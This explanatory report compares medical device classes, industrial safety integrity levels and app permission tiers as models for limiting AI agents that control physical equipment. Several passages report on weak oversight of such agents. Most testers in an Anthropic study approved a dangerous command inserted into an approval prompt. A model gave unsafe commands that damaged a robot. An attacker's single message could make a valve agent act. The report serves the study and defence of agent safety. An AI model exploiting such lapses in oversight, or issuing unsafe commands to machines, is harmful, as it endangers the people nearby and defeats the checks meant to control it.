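Under the EU's Rule 12, a device that delivers drugs in a potentially hazardous way is in class IIb, so an ordinary insulin pump is probably in that class. Rule 22 puts treatment devices in the stricter class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how they manage the patient, and it gives closed-loop systems as an example. A closed-loop system, such as an automated insulin system, measures the results of its own actions and adjusts.

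A closed-loop insulin system is in class II in the United States and class III in the EU, though the insulin is equally dangerous in both. The classes differ mostly because the two sets of rules treat a risk differently once regulators know how to control it. The FDA moved the system's parts down a class when it could write adequate special controls for them. The EU rule keeps closed-loop systems in class III no matter how well people understand them, unless lawmakers change it.

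Both approaches have advantages. The American one lets a company improve a sensor without having the whole system reviewed again. But each new product can reach the market because it resembles an earlier one, so small differences could add up to a large one that nobody has tested properly. The European approach requires an outside body to examine each product in full, which costs more and may delay a better pump. The device classes don't show which approach leads to fewer patient injuries.

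The EU is also strict about software that only gives advice. Under Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions is in class III, the top class, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An app that recommends an insulin dose could therefore be in class III even though the patient has to press the button. By contrast, Anthropic's physical controls for machines that act on the human body no longer apply when a person approves each action. The EU rule seems wiser, because a patient who trusts the app will usually take the dose it recommends.

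Strict classes can also drive useful products off the market. The European Commission found that the current regulation has made devices safer, but at "high and often disproportionate" cost, and has made some niche and innovative devices harder to get. When the stricter rules took effect in 2021, there were too few outside bodies to check medical devices, though there are now 51.

The Commission's plan would lower the class of some products, including some software, and reduce outside checks on medium-risk devices. The plan's summary doesn't mention closed-loop systems. Parliament's health committee largely kept the plan, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December.

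### Updating software after approval

Software changes after approval, while a heart valve stays the same. Requiring a new application for every update would lead companies to put off fixing mistakes, but never requiring one would let a company win approval for one program and sell another.

FDA's compromise is a plan that the maker and the agency agree on before the maker changes the device. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers devices that use AI. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the changes the maker expects to make, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

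Suppose a company wants to retrain its insulin controller every year on data from more users. It would describe the retraining, set the tests in advance, and explain how they would catch a version that gives children too much insulin. If next year's version passes, the company can release it without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, stress that some changes still need a new application. Using the controller to deliver a different drug would clearly be one of them.

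RAPS, a professional society for people who work on device regulation, reports that an international forum of regulators has also taken up the idea. The Commission's plan would let European makers agree on such changes with the outside body that certified them. At present, the maker of a class III device must get that body's approval for any change that could affect safety or performance.

Pre-agreed plans would be useful for agents because vendors replace their models often. A laboratory might spend a month testing an agent on its liquid handler, and the vendor might retire the model a few months later. With a plan, the laboratory would already know which tests the next model must pass before it received the old one's permissions. Until it passed them, the new model could read the instruments but not move anything.

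The tests would be harder to write than FDA's. An insulin controller produces a dose, and its maker can check that its doses are sensible over thousands of simulated days. An agent produces plans, code and commands for tasks nobody has thought of yet. The laboratory could test the 20 procedures it runs most often and allow the new model to do only those, but the agent would then be much less general.

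### A model with no single purpose

Intended use is a good way to classify a product that has one, but a general-purpose model doesn't. People use the same model to write wedding speeches, fix software and ask about their medicines, and its vendor can truthfully say that it isn't for any of these in particular. Under EU law, general-purpose software is explicitly not a medical device, even when a hospital uses it. In the US, the FDA can look past a disclaimer to a company's advertising and conduct, but it still needs evidence that the company meant the product for a medical purpose.

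Whether the law applies therefore depends on who connects the model to the pump. If a startup builds an insulin controller on a general model and sells it, the startup is a device maker. It has to produce the clinical evidence and meet the special controls, even though another company can change the model its product relies on. The startup would probably need the vendor to promise not to change that version for years. If the vendor itself advertised its model for dosing insulin, it would be a device maker with the same obligations.

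A patient could connect a model to a pump at home. No company has offered that combination for medical use, so the model would still fall outside the medical device classes. Anthropic's policy sets conditions for machines that adjust drug doses, but this probably doesn't make Claude a medical device, because restricting a use is very different from promoting it.

Patients have already done something similar without language models. In the 2010s, people with diabetes found that some older insulin pumps accepted radio commands from devices their makers had never approved. They wrote their own controllers and shared the code for free, years before most could buy an automated system. Many were delighted with the results. In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorized combinations after one of them gave a patient too much insulin. In 2023 it cleared an app based on one of the homemade systems, after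 a nonprofit took the app through the normal review process.

This history partly supports both sides. The homemade systems evidently met a need, and at least one was good enough to become the basis for an approved product. But FDA's classes did not protect the patients who built these systems, because the law regulates companies that offer devices, and these patients were making their own.

A modern pump gives more protection here than the law does. It has to pair securely with a controller, so it should reject commands from a general model that has never been paired with it. The model's lack of a medical device class therefore matters less if the actuator accepts commands only from approved controllers. But a model that can operate the owner's phone might still be able to use the pump's own app, which secure pairing wouldn't prevent.

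### What vendors can borrow

The most useful idea to take from medicine is to approve a defined combination of parts. A home platform could approve one agent program for use with two models of lock, without deciding whether agents in general may unlock doors. It could require the owner to confirm on a phone and the lock to record every command. If this works, other makers could apply to join. This is narrower than allowing any agent to unlock doors, but it would still help some of the people who can't turn a key.

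Approving combinations gets much harder as agents gain tools. An insulin system has three parts, and the FDA knows what each is for. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs, not counting longer sequences or the order of the steps, and nobody will test them all. A vendor could approve combinations only for, say, three dangerous actuators, but it would have to be sure that the other 47 tools couldn't reach those three.

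The users of a medical device are also usually known. A doctor prescribes the insulin, someone enters settings for that patient, and the maker must have a training plan. When an agent opens a garage door, the person underneath may be a neighbor's child whom no one has trained or told about the agent. A vendor can ask its customer to take responsibility, but the customer can't accept the risk on behalf of passersby.

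Inspection would be the hardest part to copy. The EU's outside bodies audit each manufacturer at least once a year, make unannounced visits, and can suspend its certificate if the products don't match the approved design. They have tens of thousands of companies to visit. Inspecting millions of homes would be impractical, so a scheme for homes would have to check the lock and the agent program before sale and leave the house itself unchecked. Regular inspection is much more realistic for factories and laboratories.

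Intended use also leaves out deliberate misuse, such as a burglar's. A vendor that graded household devices by intended use alone would probably rank front-door locks among the least dangerous.

Smart plug platforms could borrow the American practice of starting unfamiliar medical devices in the strictest class. A platform could block agents from controlling a new plug until the owner labeled it "lamp", "heater", "medical equipment" or "something else". The agent could then switch lamps freely, turn heaters off but not on, and leave medical equipment alone. If a plug labeled "lamp" drew 1,500 watts, the platform could withdraw the agent's permission until someone checked the plug. Labeling would take the owner a few seconds per plug, and the power check would catch most heaters that replace lamps. The check would miss a ventilator plugged in where a lamp used to be, so anyone who depends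 on a ventilator should keep it off smart plugs.

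## How reliable must an agent be? Evidence from industrial safety integrity levels

Chemical plants and refineries have for decades used numerical limits on how often a device may fail. Medical device classes, which are based largely on purpose, don't include such limits. The industrial method implies that an agent's error rate means little on its own. Whether one dangerous command in 10,000 is acceptable may depend on whether a separate device reliably stops it.

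The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets out the method in two standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process industries such as oil, gas and chemicals. Both are about protective functions, which detect a dangerous condition and bring the equipment to a safe state, for example by cutting off the feed when the pressure in a tank gets too high.

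### Working back from the accident

Engineers start with the accident they want to prevent:

1. They estimate how often the hazard would arise if the protective function didn't exist.
2. They decide how often the plant could tolerate the accident.
3. They give credit for other safeguards, such as a relief valve or a blast wall.
4. They assign the remaining gap to the protective function, which must be reliable enough to close it.

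The size of the gap determines the safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of how reliably a protective function must work. If the function has to act less than once a year, engineers measure the chance that it fails on each such occasion, called a demand. If it has to act more often, they measure its dangerous failures per hour.

| Grade | Rarely used: chance of failure on a demand | Often used: one dangerous failure in |
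|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

According to the glossary of PR electronics, a maker of industrial signal equipment, a protective function typically consists of a sensor, a controller and a final part such as a valve. The grade applies to the whole chain, so an expensive controller doesn't help much if the valve sticks.

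### An agent on a valve

Suppose an agent sends 10 commands a day to a valve that feeds a pressurized tank, and one command in 10,000 would overfill the tank (these figures are invented). The agent sends 3,650 commands a year, so it would send one that overfills the tank 0.365 times a year, or about once every 33 months. The plant decides it can tolerate a burst tank once every 10,000 years.

For a rarely used function, the calculation is a single division, which Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* sets out. The tolerable accident rate divided by the demand rate gives the highest acceptable chance of failure:

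0.0001 ÷ 0.365 ≈ 0.00027

A pressure switch that cuts off the feed may therefore fail on about one demand in 3,650, which puts it in SIL 3.

If the agent saves so much energy that the plant lets it adjust the valve 200 times a day, the same model with the same error rate will create 7.3 hazards a year. The plant passed the limit of one demand a year at about 28 commands a day, so the hourly measure applies. Once in 10,000 years is about once in 88 million hours, which is still SIL 3 but close to the boundary with SIL 4.

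The switch has to be much more reliable, even though its grade hasn't changed. When demands are rare, a yearly test will usually find a broken switch before anyone needs it. With 7.3 demands a year, a hazardous command will arrive on average about 50 days after the switch breaks, often before the next test. Engineers therefore treat every dangerous failure of the switch as an accident. At 10 commands a day, a switch tested yearly is allowed one dangerous failure every 16 million hours. At 200 a day, it has to last more than five times as long.

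A plant can make an agent more dangerous just by using it more. A vendor's overall risk also grows with its number of customers. If 10,000 plants each tolerate one burst tank in 10,000 years, every plant can meet its target while the vendor's model is involved in an average of one burst tank a year.

Someone who wants permissions to loosen as agents improve could run the calculation in the other direction. If only one command in a million were hazardous, the switch could fail on one demand in 36, and SIL 1 would be enough. But under IEC 61511, a plant may not assume that its control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless it builds the system to the safety standard. This limit presumably applies to an agent that does the ordinary controlling. At that rate, the switch may fail on about one demand in 880, which is SIL 2, so the required level drops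 by only one grade however good the agent gets.

### Why plants separate control from shutdown

A typical plant has an ordinary control system, which keeps levels and pressures where the operators want them, and a separate safety system, which acts only when something goes wrong. The main reason for separating them is to reduce failures that affect both at once, according to the 61508 Association's guidance for plant owners (2017).

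The valve calculation divides one rate by another, which is valid only if the agent's mistakes are independent of the switch's failures. Suppose that the pressure sensor sticks at a low reading and the agent opens the valve in response. If the switch reads the same sensor, it won't act, and an accident is almost certain, not a one in 3,650 chance. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises plants to consider physical separation, different technologies for different safeguards, and independent power and maintenance.

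Separate equipment can still fail together if people neglect it. At the Buncefield fuel depot near London in December 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but staff hadn't understood that its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured more than 40 people.

For an agent, separation has to include permissions. If an agent can change the switch's threshold or put the switch into maintenance mode, the two systems are no longer separate. This can easily happen by accident, because plant engineers use the same laptops and passwords for many jobs, and an agent that helps with one job may get access to the rest.

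### Why a language model can't readily claim a SIL

The December 2025 guidance on operational technology advises against letting a plant's model handle protection as well, and the IEC standards would make it very hard to do.

IEC 61508 distinguishes random failures, such as a relay wearing out, from systematic ones, which come from design mistakes and recur under the same conditions. Its failure rates apply to random failures. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) points out that the standard treats software failures as systematic and sets no explicit rate for them. Makers mostly qualify software for a SIL by how they develop it. They specify exactly what it must do, keep the code simple enough to review, and test it against each requirement. A language model has no complete specification, and no reviewer can trace a bad command to a faulty line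 of code.

The other option is to ignore how the model works and count its failures. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 trials with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

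Ladkin gives the minimum failure-free record that would support each grade at 95 percent confidence:

| Grade | Rarely used: demands without failure | Often used: hours without failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows how long such testing would take for aircraft. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester would need about 10 billion hours to observe one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining faults are rare and each takes longer to find than the last.

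Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, describe an exception that helps the valve agent. If a system receives few inputs and processes each one quickly, a short test can cover years of its operation. Their example system receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second, so a tester could check it to the aircraft standard in 1.3 years. An agent that sends 10 commands a day also fits this exception. At 10 seconds a trial, one copy in a simulator could finish 30,000 trials in three and a half days.

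The main obstacle for a modest claim like one in 10,000 is therefore meeting the test conditions, not running enough trials. Ladkin requires the inputs in testing to have exactly the same distribution as those in use, the software to start each time from a known state, and the tester to detect every failure. Ladkin also describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

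An agent that reads maintenance notes, emails and chat messages will receive inputs that no tester sampled. If it keeps a memory, it starts each task in a different state. When the vendor replaces the model, the count goes back to zero. A plant could get much closer to Ladkin's conditions by fixing the model version, clearing the agent's memory before every command and giving it only sensor readings. Some nuclear protection software already resets itself this way, and Ladkin considers that suitable for statistical testing. But these restrictions remove most of the reasons for using an agent, and the plant could probably use a conventional controller instead.

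In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability anyone can claim for software on scientific grounds is "relatively modest", and he was writing about programs far simpler than a language model.

### How consistent current models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when a group counted only if the model got all four variants right four times each.

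These figures don't belong in the valve calculation, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and most wrong answers about coffee mugs are harmless. But the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still got 2.2 percent of single tries wrong. Operators of a plant that can allow no more than one hazardous command in 10,000 would need very good reason to believe that their own questions are so much easier.

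This may be partly because the agent doesn't have to look at anything. Visual perception errors caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to fix them. When all 16 answers had to be right, more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision questions. An agent that receives the pressure as a number is probably much more reliable than one that reads a dial through a camera.

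Repeating the question is a less promising remedy. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9 percent of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, and 97.5 percent correctly all four times. Nearly all of its errors were on questions it got wrong every time, so a majority vote among several copies would catch very few of them.

A second vendor's model would catch more errors, but perhaps not as many as a plant might hope. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while mostly getting the other three right. Butler and Finelli described a similar problem with separately written programs, where nobody could show by experiment that the programs failed independently at the level aircraft need. A model paired with a pressure switch is a better safeguard than two models trained on much of the same internet data.

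Results on longer tasks are similar. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models five times each on customer-service and general assistant tasks. Agents that completed a task in one run often failed it in another. Most handled tool errors well, but many did worse when given the same instruction in different words. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly, far less than accuracy, though the newest models broke rules much less often. Those models, such as GPT-5.5, are no longer the best available, so today's agents may well do better.

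### Models that move robots

Tests on robots come closest to measuring what a vendor of physical equipment needs to know. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chose every movement of a simulated two-armed robot. It succeeded in 22.5 percent of 2,100 trials, a higher rate than any of the 40 specialized robot programs on the public leaderboard. The researchers then tried it on real robots but stopped after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt. One of the 33 real trials they kept was a complete success, though these trials are a selective sample.

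Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine models on a real two-armed robot with six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. The best models scored 45 to 48 percent, with credit for partial progress and a maximum of 40 actions per trial. Fixed software kept the arms within their operating limits and capped how far they could move in one action, partly to protect people nearby. Leet and colleagues also cite another team's tests, in which Astra could write its own control programs. It succeeded at least 80 percent of the time in seven of eight setups, but it was slow and expensive.

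These scores measure task success, not the rate of dangerous failures. A robot that shoots a pen cap across the table has failed the task without hurting anyone, and one that finishes every task could still swing its arm through a space where someone's head might be. The equipment damage that Zhang and colleagues report is better evidence of danger, but they give no rate for it.

Leet and colleagues estimate that the models' scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. Safety testing may not keep up. If a trial takes five minutes, one robot working day and night needs 104 days to complete 30,000 trials. By then the vendor will probably have released a better model. Ten robots could finish in under two weeks, so a vendor could shorten the testing by paying for more robots.

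### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards bodies have started to address AI directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI used inside a protective function, AI-controlled equipment guarded by conventional protective functions, and AI used to help engineers design protective functions. The agent on the valve is the second case, so the SIL requirement applies to the pressure switch rather than the agent.

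The report divides AI used in protective functions into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first. They are not enough for the second, but engineers can identify other methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. Nobody has identified such methods for the third. A small, fixed model that recognizes one kind of object might reach the second class. A general-purpose language model that can call tools seems much closer to the third, at least for now.

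TR 5469 is guidance, so a company can't comply with it as it would with a standard. Nemko, a certification company, describes it as a foundation for a successor, TS 22440. The successor was still being drafted this year. Voting on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, closed on April 11. Without settled requirements, makers have another reason, besides the EU's Machinery Regulation, to keep learned software out of the protective part.

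### Operators make mistakes too

Defenders of agents can fairly object that people, the alternative, also sometimes open the wrong valve. Engineers often estimate human error rates with HEART, a method that the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s. It gives a basic error rate of one in 2,500 for a completely familiar and well-practised task with time to correct mistakes. For a quick routine task that takes little skill, the rate is one in 50. Engineers then multiply the rate to account for poor conditions, by up to 11 if the person is short of time.

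An agent that issues one hazardous command in 10,000 compares well with a good operator by HEART's error rates, although HEART also counts harmless errors. At the best of those rates, an operator who made 10 adjustments a day would get one wrong about every eight months. Because operators make such errors, plants used pressure switches long before language models existed.

The objection is a strong argument against banning agents from valves altogether, because a ban leaves the job to people who may do it no better, but it doesn't support removing the switch.

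People also did worse than the best models on Kelly and colleagues' questions, getting 90.8 percent right, though they answered only one question from each group, once, and without a calculator. People were weakest at logic and arithmetic, while models were weakest at images. So an agent that replaces an operator may make fewer mistakes overall but still make some that no operator would, and the plant's existing safeguards may not cover those.

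An operator who misunderstands a valve also endangers only one plant, while identical copies of a model share the mistake.

### Attackers don't have an error rate

SIL calculations count worn-out parts and honest mistakes, but not attacks. An attacker who finds one message that makes the agent open the valve can keep sending it, so the error rate for that message is close to 100 percent. Thirty thousand trials without an error provide no evidence about how the agent will respond to a message that wasn't tested. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements for a similar reason, since they set out to measure how agents behave under natural variation.

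An attacker can also target the agent and the protective function together, which violates the assumption that they fail independently. In 2017, attackers planted malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, apparently because the attackers made a mistake, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack.

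IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider security, as Ladkin notes, but they have no reliable attack rate to use in the calculation. IEC 62443, a separate family of standards, instead grades protection by the skill and resources of the attacker it should withstand. BSI, Britain's standards body, says TS 22440 will cover in general terms how security threats affect the safety of AI systems.

A plain pressure switch with no network connection is still a good defense, because an attacker has to be physically at the plant to disable it.

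A front door has no such backstop, so safety depends entirely on the agent's own reliability. In the earlier break-even calculation, a ban on unlocking stopped being worthwhile once fewer than one unlocking in 40,000 was wrongful. By the rule of three, a vendor would need 120,000 trials without an error to support that figure. A simulator could run them in about two weeks at 10 seconds each, but the result would be very weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a burglar who tried something the simulator had left out.

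## Can people supervise what they approve? Evidence from app permissions

A vendor that can't show its agent is reliable enough can have a person oversee the agent's control of the machine. Graded schemes do this in their hardest cases. For example, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can stop the equipment, and smart-home companies ask for a PIN. Both safeguards rely on the person paying attention.

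Phone apps are a good test of that assumption because they have been asking owners for permission for more than 15 years, and researchers have measured how people respond.

### Who can grant a permission

Android, Google's operating system for phones, sorts protected functions into tiers, which Google's *Permissions on Android* describes for developers.

| Tier | Who grants it | Example |
|---|---|---|
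| Normal | The system, automatically, when the user installs the app | Changing the wallpaper |
| Dangerous | The user, when the app asks | Using the microphone |
| Special | The user, with a switch in the phone's settings | Drawing over other apps |
| Signature or privileged | Whoever built the software that defines the permission | Restarting the phone |

For ordinary apps, the last tier works as a category ban. The Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's code and the requirements for phone makers, allows privileged permissions only for apps that come preloaded in a protected part of the system. An app from the store can't ask the user for one, so the user can't grant it, either carelessly or on purpose. But the ban depends on who supplied the app, so the phone maker's own software can still restart the phone.

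Apple uses entitlements, which are rights written into an app's digital signature. The iPhone checks the signature and blocks any function that needs an entitlement the app doesn't have. Developers can add many entitlements themselves, but they must apply to Apple for some, such as the one that lets an app appear on a car's dashboard screen.

Google has changed how Android handles dangerous permissions, the tier that relies on the user's judgment. Before installation, early versions of Android listed all the permissions an app requested, and the user had to accept all of them or not install the app. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to request dangerous permissions while running, according to the Android Open Source Project. iPhones already did this for some permissions, such as location. Google now advises developers to ask as late as possible. For example, a messaging app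 should request microphone access only when the user presses the button to record a voice message.

### What apps may do in a car

Google also makes a version of Android that runs a car's built-in screen. This is the closest case to an AI agent that controls physical devices, because the same permission system covers both data and moving parts. Google's *Car* reference page for programmers lists the tier of each permission.

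| An ordinary app may | Examples |
|---|---|
| Read without asking | Outside temperature, fuel door |
| Read if the user agrees | Speed, brakes, pedals, mileage |
| Never read | Seat belts, airbags, crash sensors |
| Never change | Doors, windows, seats, mirrors, heating, horn, steering wheel, airbags |

The page lists 22 permissions whose names begin with "control", and 21 of them are in the top tier. The exception covers display units, such as miles or kilometers, but changing those also requires a separate permission for the carmaker's own extensions. Android Open Source Project's *Vehicle system isolation* puts that permission in the top tier, so an ordinary app apparently can't change the units either.

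Every vehicle permission in the middle tier concerns information. Speed is in this tier because it can be sensitive, according to the Android Open Source Project. Google lets a driver decide what information an app may get about the car, but never whether the app may move part of it. Graded schemes for agents leave this kind of decision to the user when they ask for approval of a physical action.

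Over time, Google has let apps read some car data with the user's approval. Six permissions, apparently meant for third-party apps, let a user share data such as tire pressure and steering angle, which otherwise require a top-tier permission. No control permission has a version that users can grant.

The ban is crude. The glove box is in the same tier as the airbags, and an owner can't allow an independent app to close the windows when it rains. The ban also doesn't cover every agent, since a carmaker could preload an assistant built on a language model and give it control of the doors.

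### What a store can refuse

An app store can stop apps from requesting a permission that the operating system would let users grant. In October 2018, Google (2018) announced that its Play store would limit which apps could ask for access to text messages and call logs. By early 2020, Google (2020) reported that the number of apps with this access had fallen 98 percent. Google said the remaining 2 percent needed the data for their core tasks, according to Engadget's *Android saw a 98 percent drop in apps* (2020).

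That count of apps doesn't measure how many people were protected from harm, and some of the apps that lost access were probably useful. Still, users could already refuse these requests, and most of the apps kept making them until Google intervened.

Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* sets the current rule. An app may generally ask to read texts only if the user has made it the phone's default texting app or default assistant, and it must stop reading them as soon as it loses that role. Google allows exceptions, but in January 2027 it will end the one that lets apps read the call log to verify an account by phone call.

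A home platform could copy the idea of a default app. The household would name one agent that may ask to unlock doors, and the platform would refuse such requests from all other agents without prompting the household.

Google Play also has a rule aimed at agents. Android's accessibility functions let an app read the screen and press buttons for someone who can't. An agent with the same access could operate any app on the phone, including one that controls the front-door lock, and it might be able to press "Allow" when a prompt appeared. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* therefore forbids apps from using these functions to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". It allows fixed scripts, such as one that always performs the same action after the same trigger.

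Google has enforced this wording since January 28, 2026. It explained that autonomous apps could change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

Tools that exist mainly to help people with disabilities are exempt once Google has verified them. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it helps some people who can't use their hands. A ban on AI agents unlocking doors could include a similar exemption for residents who can't turn a key. But a reviewer can check what an app is for much more easily than a lock company can check who lives in a house.

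### How people respond to prompts

The first careful measurements of Android's permission prompts were discouraging. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android still asked users to approve all of an app's permissions at installation.

In the survey, each person saw three permission warnings from a set of 11 and chose answers describing what each would let an app do. Only 3 percent got all three right. In the laboratory, participants installed an app on their own phones while a researcher watched. Seventeen percent paid attention to the permissions, the same share as in the survey, and 42 percent didn't know that permissions existed.

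A fifth of the laboratory group did much better and could describe a specific time when they had canceled an installation because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect everyone else by writing reviews. This is reasonable for apps, because a flashlight app that reads contacts does so to all its users. Reviews wouldn't help much with physical actions, because no reviewer can know whether a child is standing under a particular garage door at a given moment.

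Asking at the moment of use should be better when the user can see what the app is doing, but often they can't. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week and recorded 27 million requests by apps for protected functions. Three-quarters of the requests came when the person had no sign that the app was running, often because the screen was off.

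The researchers then looked at the kinds of data access for which an earlier proposal would have required a prompt, such as access to location and text messages. Apps accessed such data about 5,100 times a day per person, or once every 17 seconds, which is too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time.

At the end of the week, participants saw screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made one of these requests. They said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35 percent, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. About half of the unwanted requests seemed to them unrelated to the app's purpose. These answers may overstate how often people would refuse in practice, because saying no to a researcher a few days later has no consequences.

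Wijesekera and colleagues also argue against asking only the first time. A user may reasonably share their location with a map app while using it, then be surprised that the app keeps reading it overnight. The problem is worse for an actuator. An owner who lets an agent open the garage while standing in the driveway hasn't agreed to let it open the garage at 3 a.m., but permission at first use would cover both.

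### What coding agents' users approve

The best recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which originally asked the user before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts. About half of command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25 percent of interactive sessions start with all prompts bypassed.

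The 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 99 percent of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of them. Finding out what reviewers miss requires showing them commands they should refuse.

Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

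Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated classifier, which caught 89 percent. Its published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If either could veto a command, the person and the classifier together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands. The classifier alone stopped 937.

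Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, because prompts slow its product down. The testers were working on a practice project where nothing of theirs was at risk, and they may have been keen to finish. Programmers protecting their own files probably do better. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

The testers failed on nearly nine in ten demands, while SIL 1, the lowest industrial safety grade, allows at most one failure in ten. The classifier's failure rate came close to meeting SIL 1, but a SIL claim requires much more than one test on coding commands.

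The earlier front-door calculation assumed that asking owners would stop nine out of ten wrongful unlockings, cutting the expected loss from $2.00 to $0.20. If owners caught them at the testers' rate, the loss would fall only to $1.73, still far above the $0.50 that an unlocking is worth to the resident. Asking owners would be better than a ban only if they caught more than three-quarters of wrongful unlockings.

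Owners might be able to supervise an agent's requests to control devices in their home. "Unlock the front door?" is much easier to understand than a line of code, and such requests would arrive a few times a day instead of 50 times in a session. An owner who is at work and hasn't asked for anything has a good chance of noticing an unexpected request. A vendor should test whether real owners do notice before relying on their approval.

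Factories are a bigger worry, because Anthropic's usage policy doesn't require its physical controls when a person approves each action. A press operator who has tapped "yes" 50 times this morning is in much the same position as the testers who caught one dangerous command in 20. Approval is a poor substitute for a limit on force, and the policy would be safer if it required the limit even with approval.

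Anthropic has largely stopped relying on user approval for code. Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans have used the classifier by default, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### From operator to observer

Approving each action is only one way a person can be involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes five roles for the user, each leaving more to the agent than the one before. The essay's example is a research assistant, but the roles also fit an agent that works with a factory hoist.

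| Role | What the user does | With a hoist |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs the work and calls on the agent for help | Drives the hoist while the agent suggests an order for the loads |
| Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Lifts the awkward loads and leaves the rest to the agent |
| Consultant | Gives direction while the agent plans and acts | Changes the lifting plan before and during the job |
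| Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent | Taps "yes" before a lift over a walkway |
| Observer | Reads the logs and can switch everything off | Watches, with a stop button |

The essay treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability. A vendor can build a highly capable agent and still make it consult the user at every step.

Safety rules for machines mostly use the last two roles, approver and observer, in which the person does the least. Someone who supervises a hoist under Anthropic's policy is close to being an observer. Yet *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* says approvers are best suited to work with many low-stakes decisions, and warns that bored users may rubber-stamp what they see. It supports using observers mainly when the agent works in a closed environment or when a user's interference would make the result worse, and neither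 is true of a hoist above a busy factory floor.

Some evidence suggests that people drift toward these roles by themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reprinted by The Greek Courier, found that as Claude Code users gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. This looks like a sensible way to manage a coding agent, because a user who interrupts too late can usually restore the files.

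### Watching a machine that moves

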